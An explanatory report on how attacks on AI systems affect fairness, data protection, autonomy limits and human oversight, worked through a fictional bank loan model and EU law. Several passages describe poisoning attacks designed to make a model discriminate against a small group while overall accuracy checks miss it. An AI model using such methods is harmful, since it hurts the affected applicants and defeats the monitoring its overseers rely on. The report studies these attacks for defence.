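# Fairness, data protection, limits on autonomy and human oversight when an AI system is attacked or misused

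## The objectives, the threats, and what it means for an objective to hold

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems screen loan applications, answer customers' questions, filter what people post online and carry out long tasks with little supervision. People require these systems to be accurate, resist tampering, treat groups of people fairly, protect personal data, act only within set limits and stay under human control. Each of these properties is a quality objective. Laws and technical standards impose some of them, and organisations adopt others by choice.

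The objectives are easiest to meet when everyone involved means well. An attacker who tampers with a system can undermine several of them at once, and the measures used to stop the attacker can also undermine them. Someone then has to decide which objectives must hold even during an attack and which may be relaxed. That decision depends on what each objective means and how to tell whether it has failed.

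### The five objectives

Published lists of what makes AI trustworthy overlap but differ. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the risk framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), names seven characteristics, including security, privacy and fairness. It does not list human oversight separately but covers it largely under safety, as the ability to shut down, modify or intervene in a system. The Australian government's principles place oversight under accountability, according to the summary reproduced in *Implementing Responsible AI* (Sanderson, Douglas and Lu, 2023). Attacks put particular strain on five objectives, and a fictional bank that uses an AI model to screen loan applications can illustrate them all.

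Security has three parts. Confidentiality means outsiders cannot read what they have no right to read, such as applicants' records or the model's internal parameters. Integrity means nobody can make the system decide in ways the bank does not intend. Availability means the service works when people need it.

Non-discrimination means that the system does not treat people worse because of the group they belong to. Researchers usually track it through a group gap, the difference between two groups in an error rate or in the rate of favourable outcomes. Konstantinov and Lampert (2021), in *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data*, use two versions. Under demographic parity, the gap is

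|P(approved | group 0) − P(approved | group 1)|

where P stands for probability. Under equal opportunity, the same subtraction covers only people who deserve the favourable outcome, here the applicants who would repay:

|P(approved | group 0, would repay) − P(approved | group 1, would repay)|

These versions of fairness can conflict. If a smaller share of applicants in one group would repay, a model that gives good borrowers in every group the same chance of approval will still approve the groups at different rates. NIST also points out that a system with balanced predictions may still be unusable for people with disabilities, so a small gap between groups does not show that a system is fair.

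Data protection covers information about people. Sanderson and colleagues define privacy in machine learning as preventing leaks of sensitive data through the algorithm itself, which differs from guarding a database with passwords. For example, an outsider may work out from a model's answers whether a given person's record was in its training data, which is called membership inference. Data protection overlaps with confidentiality, but confidentiality also protects secrets that aren't about people, such as the model's parameters. Data protection also binds the bank, which may hold a record properly and then use it for something the applicant never expected.

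Limits on autonomy are restrictions on what a system may do without a person's approval. They matter most for agents, which are programs that use a language model to repeatedly plan a step, use a tool such as a web browser, and read the result. The bank might let an agent collect documents but forbid it to grant a loan by itself. Human oversight consists of the arrangements that let people understand, check, override or stop the system. A loan officer who sees the grounds for a refusal and has the power to reverse it exercises oversight, but one who clicks "confirm" four hundred times a day probably does not.

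### Attack, misuse and the threat model

An attack is an attempt to make a system behave in ways its provider and users don't intend, or to extract information from it. (The provider develops the system or puts it on the market; the deployer, here the bank, uses it in its own work.) In one real case, a local government's tax system in China used facial recognition to control access. Attackers hijacked the camera feed, got in, and obtained $77 million through fraudulent invoices. Tuovinen and Halunen (2024), in *What Is an AI Vulnerability, and Why Should We Care?*, list this among the few cases they could find in which someone exploited a weakness in an AI component and did demonstrable harm.

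Misuse is the use of a working system, by someone with access to it, for a harmful or forbidden purpose. One example is a faked video of Ukraine's president. A public database of AI vulnerabilities has an entry for it, but Tuovinen and Halunen object that such entries arguably describe no failure of the technology.

The line between attack and misuse blurs when a user has to defeat a safeguard before the misuse can begin. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a US government taxonomy of attacks, sorts attackers' goals into breaking availability, violating integrity and compromising privacy. For systems that generate text or images, it adds the goal of getting round the owner's restrictions on use. On that view a "jailbreak", a prompt written to make a chatbot ignore its safety rules, is an attack carried out to enable misuse. Tuovinen and Halunen set out a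 rival view, in which a general-purpose tool is by nature open to bad uses and the safeguards are arbitrary constraints added to it. The choice of label matters in practice because an engineer can repair a flaw, whereas a harmful use of a sound tool leaves the provider to decide whom to refuse.

Calling something an attack also does not imply that the attacker is in the wrong. Some people wear specially made spectacle frames or stickers to defeat facial recognition in public places, and may see this as defending their privacy. Artists can use Nightshade, a tool that subtly alters images to spoil AI models trained on them without permission. The operators of those AI systems would call both groups attackers, and both fit the definition above.

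Any definite claim about an objective under attack must specify which attacks count. A threat model does this by stating who the attacker is, what they can reach and how much they can change. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish attackers by what they know and what they control, which may be the training data, the model's parameters, the inputs, the source code, or only the ability to send queries. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, a black-box attacker knows little or nothing beyond its answers, and a grey-box attacker knows something in between. *Security and Privacy of AI* (Cavallaro and De Cristofaro, 2023) also distinguishes attackers by whether they strike during training or use, and whether they interfere or only watch. For the bank, the attacker in the threat model might be a company that supplies 3 per cent of the training records, can alter those records at will,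 and knows what type of model the bank trains but not its parameters.

The white-box attacker is the least realistic of these but the most useful for testing, since a system that withstands someone who knows everything about it will withstand the rest. We know much less about how often real attacks happen. Tuovinen and Halunen searched six incident databases in November 2023 and found six cases that fully met their criteria and 27 that partly did. They concluded that the problem was probably still small, but acknowledged that victims may hide incidents and that keyword searches miss some. Their count also predates the wide use of AI agents, so it is a poor guide to how common attacks are now.

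### How an objective fails

An attack can break an objective directly. Tampering with the bank's training data so that the model rejects more applicants from one group breaks non-discrimination, and extracting applicants' records through the model's answers breaks data protection.

The defence can also do the damage, even if no attacker has touched the system. Suppose the bank, worried about tampering, discards every training record that looks unusual. Genuine records from a small immigrant community may look unusual too, and each one discarded is a false positive, meaning a harmless person, record or request that a defence treats as hostile. With fewer of that community's records in the training data, the model may be less accurate for its members.

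Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025), in *Amulet*, a software library for measuring such side effects, call a defence's influence on the risk it targets an intended interaction and its influence on any other risk an unintended one. Their example is adversarial training, which hardens a model by training it on deliberately misleading inputs but can leave it less fair and more exposed to privacy attacks. Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023), in *SoK*, a survey of these interactions, conjecture that the common cause is overfitting and memorisation, meaning how closely a model fits its particular training examples. Side effects can also be good. Sanderson and colleagues cite work on text classifiers in which robustness to swapped words, such as a change of gender, also improved fairness. A defence therefore needs to be measured against every objective, because its purpose does not show whether it will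 help or harm the others.

### A test for holding

An objective holds under attack if its measure stays above a set floor for every attack in the threat model. Let Q be the measure, scaled so that higher is better, let q be the floor, the lowest acceptable value, and let A be the set of attacks that the threat model allows. Then the objective holds if

min Q(a) ≥ q, taking the minimum over all attacks a in A.

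The test uses the minimum over attacks because an attacker picks the attack that works best. An average would describe an attacker who chooses at random. If A includes the case of no attack and the tester measures Q with all defences switched on, the test also detects objectives that the defences have weakened.

The bank example shows how much depends on the choice of Q. Suppose 10,000 people apply, 9,000 from a larger group and 1,000 from a smaller one. The model decides 90 per cent of cases correctly, meaning that it approves people who would repay and refuses people who would default. It approves 60 per cent of the larger group and 58 per cent of the smaller, a gap of 2 points. An attacker then poisons the training data, tampering with it so that the trained model misbehaves. The retrained model treats the larger group as before but approves only 45 per cent of the smaller one, which widens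 the gap to 15 points.

In the smaller group, 130 people have lost their loans. Suppose 115 of them would have repaid and 15 would have defaulted. The model then makes 115 new mistakes and corrects 15 old ones. That is a net loss of 100 correct decisions out of 10,000, so accuracy falls by one percentage point, to 89 per cent.

A bank that only requires 88 per cent accuracy will pass this model. If the bank also wants to limit the approval gap to 5 points, it can define Q as 100 minus the gap and set q at 95. The attack lowers Q from 98 to 85, so the minimum of Q over A is at most 85, which is below q, and non-discrimination does not hold.

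The accuracy test misses this harm because the affected group is a small share of applicants. When a poisoned model refuses more people from one group and changes no other decision, overall accuracy can fall by at most the group's share of applicants times the drop in its approval rate, which here is 0.10 × 13, or 1.3 points. If the group were half that size, the same drop in its approval rate would lower overall accuracy by at most 0.65 points.

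Researchers have designed attacks that aim to make a model less fair while keeping its accuracy steady. *Fairis* (2026), which proposes a defence for models that several parties train together, describes an attack called EAB-FL that finds parameters the model can spare and uses them to inject bias while maintaining overall accuracy. *Adversarial Bias* (2025) describes a poisoning method with settings for trading damage to fairness against loss of accuracy, so an attacker can aim for unfairness that an accuracy check will miss.

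Konstantinov and Lampert study the worst case, in which an attacker who knows all the data and the learning algorithm can change a randomly chosen fraction of the training records (less than half) in any way. They prove that for some learning problems, no algorithm can then guarantee a result close to the best attainable balance of accuracy and fairness, even with unlimited data. The unavoidable gap is inversely proportional to the smaller group's share of the population, so rare groups are the hardest to protect. The attacker can also make the model heavily biased while keeping it as accurate as any model could be. This bias might go unnoticed for a long time, especially if the operator withholds applicants' group membership from the system to protect privacy.

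These theorems describe the worst case, and a supplier who controls 3 per cent of the records and knows little else will usually do less damage. But they show that for some combinations of q and A, engineers cannot meet the floor whatever they build. The bank must then accept a lower floor or shrink A, for instance by controlling more tightly who may contribute data.

In practice, nobody can try every attack in A, so a test yields only the lowest value found so far, and the true minimum may be lower. Vassilev and colleagues observe that new defences often look very powerful until someone tries an attack their designers did not foresee. They also report a theoretical result that if a language model has any nonzero probability of producing an unwanted output, some prompt will trigger it. The objective "never produces this output" therefore cannot hold for such a model when A contains every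 possible prompt. A provider can still make the triggering prompt harder to find, which amounts to defending against a smaller A.

The choice of q is also a matter of judgement rather than a technical matter. NIST leaves the thresholds to people and notes that measuring a trade-off does not determine how to resolve it.

### Hold, degrade or suspend

There are three options for each objective during an attack. It may have to hold fully, so that the floor stays at its everyday level. It may be allowed to degrade to a lower floor, fixed in advance. Or the operator may suspend it, with no floor until the emergency ends. For the bank, the options might look like this.

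| Objective | Hold fully | Degrade to a floor | Suspend for a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security (availability) | All applicants get normal service | Decisions take days instead of minutes | The bank takes the service offline |
| Non-discrimination | The approval gap stays at 2 points | The gap may widen to 5 points | The bank stops checking the gap until the attack is over |
| Data protection | Investigators see only what staff see every day | Investigators read the records of flagged accounts | Investigators read everyone's records |
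| Limits on autonomy | A person approves every account freeze | The system may freeze accounts for an hour | The system takes any defensive step without asking |
| Human oversight | Staff can review every refusal | Staff review a sample | Decisions go out unreviewed |

The idea in the middle column has a long history in engineering. In *Survivability Architectures*, Knight, Sullivan and colleagues (2000) wrote about the computer systems behind banking, transport and power. They called a system survivable if it continues to provide service, possibly degraded, through failures and malicious attacks, and they wanted its owners to specify in advance how it must respond to each foreseeable event. In *On the Definition of Survivability*, Knight and Sullivan argued that the usual measures of dependability fell short because they did not treat degraded service as an explicit requirement. NIST has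 since applied a similar idea to AI, saying that a resilient system should be able to "degrade safely and gracefully".

The idea applies only imperfectly to the other objectives. A payment network running at half speed inconveniences all its customers, but when an approval gap widens from 2 points to 5, one group bears the whole loss and may have little say in where the floor is set. Suspending an objective carries another risk, because, as Knight and colleagues warned, any mechanism that can reconfigure a critical system in an emergency becomes an attractive target for an adversary. A switch that turns off human review during an attack is such a mechanism, and attackers who want to avoid human review have a reason to trigger it.

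The main argument for keeping these objectives in force during an attack is that the people harmed are usually not the attackers. The 130 applicants who lost their loans had done nothing to the bank. Vassilev and colleagues note that when someone hides instructions in a web page or an email that an AI system will read, the victim is in many cases the system's own user. Likewise, four of the six incidents that Tuovinen and Halunen found harmed ordinary users of a platform or a software package, who were exposed to hate speech, disinformation, a traumatising video or malicious code. If fairness or data protection lapsed whenever an attack began, these people would lose their protection because of something a stranger did, and when they needed it most. The argument is weaker where the person who claims the protection is the attacker, for example when investigators want to read the attacker's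 own messages.

The main argument for letting the other objectives yield to security is that an insecure system cannot protect any of them. If outsiders control the training data, the bank's fairness figures describe a model the outsiders chose, and if they can read the database, its privacy policy gives little protection. Tuovinen and Halunen treat security as a precondition of several other ethical principles, perhaps all of them. On this reasoning, a few days of wider data access or unreviewed decisions may be acceptable if they help the bank regain control, since the other objectives cannot recover until security does.

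Tuovinen and Halunen also say that security is not sufficient for the other objectives, which the argument that those objectives should yield to security often overlooks. The other objectives need security, but giving one of them up will not necessarily restore it. A bank that has found poisoned records gains nothing against the poisoner by ignoring the approval gap, and it may lose the one measurement that exposed the attack. Wider access to logs, by contrast, could help the bank find out who did it. It also matters whose security is protected. A deployer tends to think first of its own assets, whereas the ethical guidelines that Tuovinen and Halunen reviewed treat security mainly as a duty to the people the system affects. An emergency measure can protect the deployer's assets while harming those people.

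## What the law and standards require

The most detailed rules on these questions are in the European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law that treats AI systems much like other products that must be safe before they are sold. Its heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems. Some of these are products or safety components, such as those in medical devices, that already need an independent check under other EU law. Others are used for sensitive purposes listed in an annex to the Act, such as hiring, policing, border control and judging people's creditworthiness. The fictional bank's loan model is therefore high-risk, and a bank that builds the model for its own use is both provider and deployer. The annex's entry on creditworthiness exempts systems for detecting financial fraud. A filter that flags suspicious applicants could therefore escape the duties that apply to the loan model it protects, even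 though its false positives harm the same people.

The high-risk duties do not bind anyone yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but six days earlier the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the purposes in the annex, including credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The legislators blamed delays in writing technical standards and in setting up national authorities. A system already on the market before its start date has to meet the duties only if its design changes significantly after that date, except that systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The bank could therefore keep using a loan model it launched in 2026 for years without meeting any of these duties. It is unclear whether retraining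 the model after a poisoning attack would count as a significant change.

### The duties for high-risk systems

Article 9 requires the provider to manage risk throughout the system's life. According to the European Commission's *Article 9* page, which carries the amended text, the provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks that the system poses to health, safety and fundamental rights when used as intended. It must also evaluate the risks of "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which the Act defines as use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. This definition covers careless as well as malicious misuse.

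The step that requires the provider to adopt countermeasures refers only to the risks of intended use, while the provider must only estimate and evaluate the risks of misuse. However, a later paragraph of the same article calls for reducing all the identified risks as far as technically feasible. The European Commission's *Recital 65* page also calls for the provider to mitigate risks "in light of" both intended purpose and foreseeable misuse. Recitals explain the reasons for a law but are not strictly binding, so a provider that wanted to do the minimum would have some room to argue that it need not adopt countermeasures against misuse.

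Article 9 also comes close to the test for holding under attack. Providers must test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined in advance, which correspond to the measure Q and the floor q. They must consider how the steps they take to meet the different requirements interact, and the remaining risk must be acceptable. But the article does not list the attacks, A, so the provider decides which attacks to try against which metric.

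Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires providers to examine their data sets for biases that could harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them (European Commission, *Article 10*). Data sets must also be sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. These two requirements can conflict during a poisoning attack, because discarding every odd-looking record removes errors but can leave a small community less well represented.

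Article 14 requires systems that people can effectively oversee. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to spot anomalies, resist the tendency to rely too much on the system, override its output, and stop it in a safe state. The measures must match the system's risks and level of autonomy. Oversight must address the risks of both intended use and foreseeable misuse, and it matters most where risks remain despite other safeguards. The duty still applies if an outsider has poisoned the loan model, because loan officers are using it as intended.

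The same article also lets lawmakers relax a minimum safeguard for the sake of security. When a system identifies people from biometric data such as their faces, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers may waive this requirement in EU or national law for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. The waiver does not depend on an emergency, and it applies in areas where a false match can do a person especially serious harm.

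The Act has no separate article on limits on autonomy. The nearest provision, a recital reproduced on Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73* page, calls for built-in constraints that the system itself cannot override, "where appropriate". That wording addresses a system that exceeds its limits, but not an outsider who removes them.

According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk AI systems must have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and perform consistently throughout their life. They must also be resilient when outsiders without permission exploit weaknesses to change what the systems produce, how people use them or how well they work. Where appropriate, technical solutions must prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks, including poisoning of training data or components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality.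 Because confidentiality attacks are included, membership inference falls under a security duty as well as data protection law.

### What "appropriate" leaves open

Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, interpret "robustness" in Article 15 as covering accidental problems, such as noisy data or a change in the population, and "cybersecurity" as covering deliberate ones. They point out that systems must be "as resilient as possible" against errors and faults but only "resilient" against attackers. They read this as a slightly lower standard for attacks, because a provider has less control over what attackers do. The law accepts some remaining risk because nobody can foresee every attack and attackers adapt.

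The appropriate level also depends on the system's purpose, the state of the art and the Act's other requirements. Nolte and colleagues conclude that providers will have to resolve trade-offs themselves, then justify and document their choices. Teichmann, in *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act*, reads the Act as combining precaution with proportionality, so that providers must anticipate foreseeable misuse and apply measures that reflect the state of the art. The standard can therefore rise without any change in the law. As tools for measuring how defences affect fairness become common, providers will find it harder to justify not using them.

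None of the four articles expressly requires testing for discrimination while a system is under attack. Article 10 deals with bias in data sets. Article 15 covers bias only in systems that keep learning after release, where biased outputs may be reused as training data. For example, if the bank's model refuses most applicants from one district, the bank never finds out which of those refused would have repaid, and the next version may refuse them again. The rule on these feedback loops is in the paragraph on errors and faults, not the one on attackers. Nolte and colleagues observe that fairness and robustness researchers have traditionally worked in different communities and still debate whether the two goals conflict.

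A duty to test for discrimination under attack can still be derived from the other provisions, and the best basis is probably Article 9, which requires the provider to identify, reduce and test for foreseeable risks to fundamental rights. Discrimination through poisoning is such a risk, because poisoning is a well-known attack listed in Article 15, and a poisoned loan model can discriminate even when the bank uses it as intended.

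Accuracy offers a second basis. Nolte and colleagues read the Act's rules on technical documentation as requiring accuracy figures for the specific groups on whom the provider intends the system to be used, as well as an overall figure. The poisoning in the bank example lowers overall accuracy by only one percentage point, but accuracy in the smaller group drops by ten points because all the additional errors fall there. A provider that reports both figures and checks them under attack would notice the larger drop. However, an attacker could widen the approval gap without lowering accuracy in either group, for instance by making the model approve too many people in one group and too few in the other.

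The argument against such a duty is that the legislators could easily have written it into the text. From 2 December 2026, the 2026 amendments ban the sale of AI systems that foreseeably and reproducibly generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, unless the provider has reasonable and adequate safeguards. The European Parliament and Council required these safeguards to take account of foreseeable misuse, and their recitals extend this to people who circumvent the safeguards without significant technical modification. Here the legislators expressly wanted a protection to withstand deliberate attempts to defeat it. However, they wrote the ban two years after the high-risk duties, so the contrast is weak evidence of what they meant by Article 15.

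Ordinary discrimination law covers part of the gap. The EU's Racial Equality Directive (2000) applies to services available to the public. It prohibits indirect discrimination, in which an apparently neutral practice puts people of a particular ethnic origin at a disadvantage, unless a legitimate aim justifies the practice and the means are appropriate and necessary. Intent is not required, so if poisoning causes a bank's model to refuse many more applicants of one origin, the bank could face a claim even though an outsider caused the change. A defence against poisoning that discards one community's genuine records would also have to be necessary, and it would not meet that condition if a more careful filter could have caught the poisoned records. However, this law gives applicants a remedy only after harm has occurred and does not oblige anyone to run a test beforehand.

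### Sensitive data for bias checks

To measure a gap between ethnic groups, the bank has to know who belongs to which group. Van Bekkum (2024) explains in *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* that deleting ethnicity from the model does not help, because other attributes can stand in for it. He gives the example of a government body that looks for students who claim larger grants by falsely saying they live away from home. Its system uses the type of education, the student's age and the distance to the parents' house, none of which reveals ethnicity by itself. To find out whether one of them stands in for ethnicity, the body needs to know the students' ethnicity. He based the example on a real audit of the Dutch agency that pays student grants.

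The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in principle prohibits the use of special categories of personal data. Four of the six characteristics protected by EU equality directives fall into these categories: disability, religion or belief, racial or ethnic origin, and sexual orientation. Age and gender do not, so the bank can more easily check for gaps between age groups or genders. Explicit consent lifts the prohibition, but van Bekkum notes that organisations often cannot obtain valid consent, for example because an applicant who needs a loan may not feel free to refuse. The GDPR also allows an exception for reasons of substantial public interest, if a law creates the exception, is proportionate, respects the essence of data protection and contains suitable safeguards.

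Article 10(5) of the original AI Act created such an exception, but only for providers of high-risk systems. The 2026 amendments deleted it and put a wider rule in a new Article 4a, which already applies, well before the high-risk duties it supports. Providers of high-risk systems may use special-category data where that is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. So may deployers of those systems, and providers and deployers of other AI systems and models, if the bias is likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or to lead to unlawful discrimination. For this second group the permission carries no obligation to run bias checks. Everyone who relies on the rule must meet these conditions:

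- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- Technical limits restrict re-use, and state-of-the-art security and privacy measures protect the data.
- Only authorised people have access, under strict and documented controls.
- Other parties do not receive the data or gain access to them.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
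- Its records explain why the processing was strictly necessary and why other data would not have sufficed.

In a joint opinion in January 2026, reported on the legal news site Mondaq, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor supported the extension's aim of easing practical difficulties but insisted that it must not lower the protection of personal data. The argument for the extension is that deployers can cause bias too. The European Parliament and Council give the example of scoring tools that public bodies use to assess applications for permits and licences, which can exclude some groups from public services. The argument against it is that more organisations will now hold lists of people's ethnicity, religion or health, which could be stolen.

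The conditions are better suited to normal operation than to an attack. Suppose the bank corrects a bias in March and deletes the ethnicity data, as it must, and someone poisons the model in June. The bank then has to collect the data again before it can tell whether the approval gap has widened. If it hires an outside firm to investigate, the ban on access by other parties appears to prevent it from sharing the data needed to measure the damage. The bank's own authorised staff could instead calculate the gap and give investigators only the totals, provided the groups are large enough that nobody can identify individuals. The bank also cannot use the data to identify the attacker, since the rule permits processing only for detecting and correcting bias.

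### Data protection law during an attack

Data protection law still applies when someone attacks an AI system. The amended AI Act preserves it for personal data processed in connection with the Act, apart from the bias rule and a separate provision on supervised trials. The GDPR has no general exception for an organisation under attack.

Article 5 of the GDPR sets out the basic principles. The bank must have a lawful ground for using people's data, not re-use the data for an incompatible purpose, use only the data it needs, keep it no longer than necessary, and protect it against unauthorised access and loss. It must also be able to demonstrate that it does all this. These principles require the bank to keep attackers away from applicants' records, but they also limit what its own security team may read in doing so. A recital recognises network security as a legitimate interest to the extent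 that the processing is strictly necessary and proportionate, so reading the records of flagged accounts is easier to justify than reading everyone's.

Article 32 of the GDPR requires security "appropriate to the risk", taking into account the state of the art, the cost and the danger to people's rights and freedoms. Its examples include encryption, replacing names with codes, restoring access to data quickly after an incident, and regularly testing whether the protections work. Unlike Article 15 of the AI Act, it is specifically about risk to individuals, so a bank that secures its trade secrets but leaves applicants' records exposed has not complied. Nolte and colleagues point out that the GDPR also expressly requires organisational measures, such as access rules and staff training, whereas the cybersecurity paragraph of Article 15 mentions only technical solutions. Deployers of high-risk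 systems have a separate duty under the AI Act to take organisational measures to ensure they follow the provider's instructions.

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing a loan qualifies, and freezing someone's account probably does too. In the *SCHUFA* case of 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that an agency's automated credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender draws strongly on it, so the lender cannot avoid the rule by having an employee pass the score along. The rule has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. Where the lender relies on a contract or consent, the applicant must still be able to give their view, contest the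 decision and have a person intervene.

In an emergency, reviewing only a sample of refusals may be lawful if an exception applies, because applicants have a right to human intervention on request, not to a human check of every decision in advance. If the bank relied on a contract or consent, it would breach the GDPR by sending out refusals that no one would review even when an applicant objected.

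Article 23 of the GDPR lets EU or national law restrict people's rights, including the right in Article 22, for purposes such as protecting public security or investigating crime. Any restriction must respect the essence of those rights and be necessary and proportionate. Such a law may not restrict Article 32. The bank cannot impose these restrictions itself, and the deadlines for reporting a breach continue to run. The GDPR's wording may change. In June 2026 member states were working on the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a package to simplify the EU's digital laws, including the GDPR.

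### The Charter's test for limiting rights

The requirement that limits be necessary and proportionate comes from the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which protects privacy, personal data and freedom from discrimination. Article 52(1) allows a limit on these rights only if it passes several tests. Courts usually take them in roughly this order:

1. A law provides for the limit.
2. The limit leaves the essence of the right intact.
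3. It genuinely serves an objective of general interest or protects other people's rights.
4. It is necessary, meaning that no less intrusive measure would work as well.
5. Its benefits are in proportion to the harm it does.

Suppose police investigating the poisoned loan model order the bank to hand over all 100,000 of its training records, under a law that permits such orders. Catching the attacker is a legitimate objective. But if the tampered records came from a supplier who contributed 3 per cent of the data, an order for those 3,000 records would probably serve the investigation just as well, so the wider order would fail at the fourth step. If the police do not know where the tampering came from, the wider order may be necessary. The fifth step then matters most, and its result depends on how serious the attack was and how sensitive the records are.

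In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the EU's Court of Justice struck down a law that made telecoms companies store records of nearly everyone's communications, partly because it covered people with no link to any crime. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the court accepted general storage of such records where a state faces a serious, genuine and present or foreseeable threat to national security, but only for a strictly limited period and subject to review by a court or independent body. The second ruling is the closest EU law comes to allowing an objective such as data protection to be suspended, but an attack on a bank's loan model would rarely be serious enough to meet its conditions.

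The test also applies to the rights that a safeguard restricts. When the European Parliament and Council banned the intimate-image systems, they acknowledged that the ban interferes with freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business. They justified the interference on the grounds that the ban protects others, covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people and, for systems with other purposes, requires only reasonable safeguards. A law that requires a strict filter against misuse needs a similar justification, because the filter also restricts people who mean no harm.

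The Charter binds EU institutions, and member states when they apply EU law. It does not bind a private bank in the same direct way, although the Court of Justice has applied the Charter's ban on discrimination in disputes between private parties. The Charter usually affects a bank indirectly, through the GDPR and the equality directives. A bank that wants to relax data protection during an attack may therefore do so only where those laws allow it, and cannot simply weigh its own security against its customers' privacy.

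### NIST and the European standards

The United States has no equivalent federal law. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which lists the characteristics of trustworthy AI, is voluntary and leaves the acceptable level of risk to each organisation. It treats trade-offs as normal, noting that the characteristics rarely all matter equally in one setting and that addressing them one by one does not make a system trustworthy. In one of its examples, privacy techniques that hide individuals in a small data set can reduce accuracy, which in turn affects decisions about fairness. The bank could face the same choice after an attack if it discovers that outsiders can infer who is in its training data and wants to add such protection.

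The framework recommends that organisations evaluate security and resilience, and separately fairness and bias. Like the AI Act, it doesn't expressly require them to evaluate fairness and bias while the system is under attack. Its guidance on when to stop is clearer than the Act's: if a system presents unacceptable risks, organisations should safely halt development and deployment until they can manage those risks. Ignoring this guidance breaks no law, but providers that breach the Act's high-risk rules will face fines once those rules apply.

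In Europe, technical standards are supposed to turn legal terms like "appropriate" into methods and measurements. The European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to produce them by 30 April 2025, including specifications for robustness and cybersecurity. Following them is voluntary, but once the Commission has accepted a standard, a provider who follows it is presumed to comply with the legal duties it covers. In July 2026, more than a year after the deadline, the European Parliament and Council cited late standards as a reason for postponing the duties for high-risk AI systems. They told the Commission to have the supporting measures ready in time for the new dates.

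Nolte and colleagues expect the standards to offer processes and metrics but not to prescribe a balance between two objectives, such as 40 to 60. A standard could still require a provider to measure the approval gap during its security tests and let the provider set the floor. That measurement would expose the attack on the bank's model, which an overall accuracy check misses.

There is a risk that companies will keep assessing security and fairness separately. Under the 2026 amendments, a high-risk system that meets the conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products, counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, to the extent that the provider's declaration covers them. Companies therefore don't have to prove the same thing twice, but one team can complete the security file under product-security rules while another completes the bias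 file under Article 10, and neither has to check how a successful attack would affect the approval gap. Article 9 still requires the provider to consider how its measures interact, and for now that general duty is the main legal link between the two files.

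## How attacks cause discrimination and expose personal data

A tampered model can be approved by both a security team that monitors only accuracy and a fairness team that tests only on clean data. The fictional bank's poisoned loan model could pass both checks. Researchers have been building such attacks since 2020. Other attacks extract information about the people in a model's training data, or about the person using it, without changing the model's decisions.

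### Measuring the damage to fairness

Most studies of these attacks report two measures. The statistical parity difference is another name for the demographic parity gap, the difference between two groups' approval rates. The equalized odds difference compares people who deserve the same decision. It takes the gap in approval rates among applicants who would repay and the gap among applicants who would default, and keeps the larger one:

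max over y of |P(approved | group 0, y) − P(approved | group 1, y)|, where y is "would repay" or "would default"

Including the applicants who would default matters because a lender can also discriminate by approving such applicants in one group but not in the other.

The table applies both measures to the bank, assuming that 5,620 of the 9,000 applicants in the larger group would repay, and 600 of the 1,000 in the smaller group. The attack does not change how the model treats the larger group.

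| | Larger group | Smaller group, before the attack | Smaller group, after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved, out of all applicants | 5,400 of 9,000 (60%) | 580 of 1,000 (58%) | 450 of 1,000 (45%) |
| Approved, out of those who would repay | 5,060 of 5,620 (90%) | 540 of 600 (90%) | 425 of 600 (71%) |
| Approved, out of those who would default | 340 of 3,380 (10%) | 40 of 400 (10%) | 25 of 400 (6%) |
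| Statistical parity difference | | 2 points | 15 points |
| Equalized odds difference | | 0 points | 19 points |

Before the attack, the model has the same approval rate in both groups for people who would repay, and likewise for people who would not, so the equalized odds difference is zero. The statistical parity difference is 2 points only because slightly fewer people in the smaller group would repay. After the attack, the equalized odds difference is larger than the statistical parity difference, because most of the people who were denied loans as a result of the attack would have repaid them.

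Some researchers divide the approval rates instead of subtracting them. The attack lowers that ratio from 0.97 to 0.75, below the 0.8 that US employment regulators use as a rule of thumb for fair selection. "EOD" stands for equalized odds difference in some papers and for the narrower equal opportunity difference in others.

### Poisoning aimed at one group

Solans, Biggio and Castillo (2020), in *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness*, appear to have been the first to design poisoning attacks to make a model discriminate. They tested their attack on synthetic data and on COMPAS, a set of records on 6,167 offenders in Florida that researchers use to predict who will be rearrested within two years. The attack widened the gap in how the model treated different groups and had a smaller effect on accuracy. It also worked when the attacker could see neither the model nor its training data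 and developed the attack on a substitute model instead. In that setting, though, its effect became erratic once the share of poisoned records passed about 20 per cent, and accuracy sometimes fell far enough to reveal the attack.

Ordinary poisoning, which aims to cause as many errors as possible, did much less harm to fairness than poisoning aimed at fairness itself. Mehrabi, Naveed and colleagues (2020) found the same on three datasets in *Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks*. Testing a defence only against attacks on accuracy therefore doesn't show whether it protects fairness. Mehrabi and colleagues suggest that an attacker might want to discredit a government agency by making its model look unfair, or to profit from skewed credit decisions.

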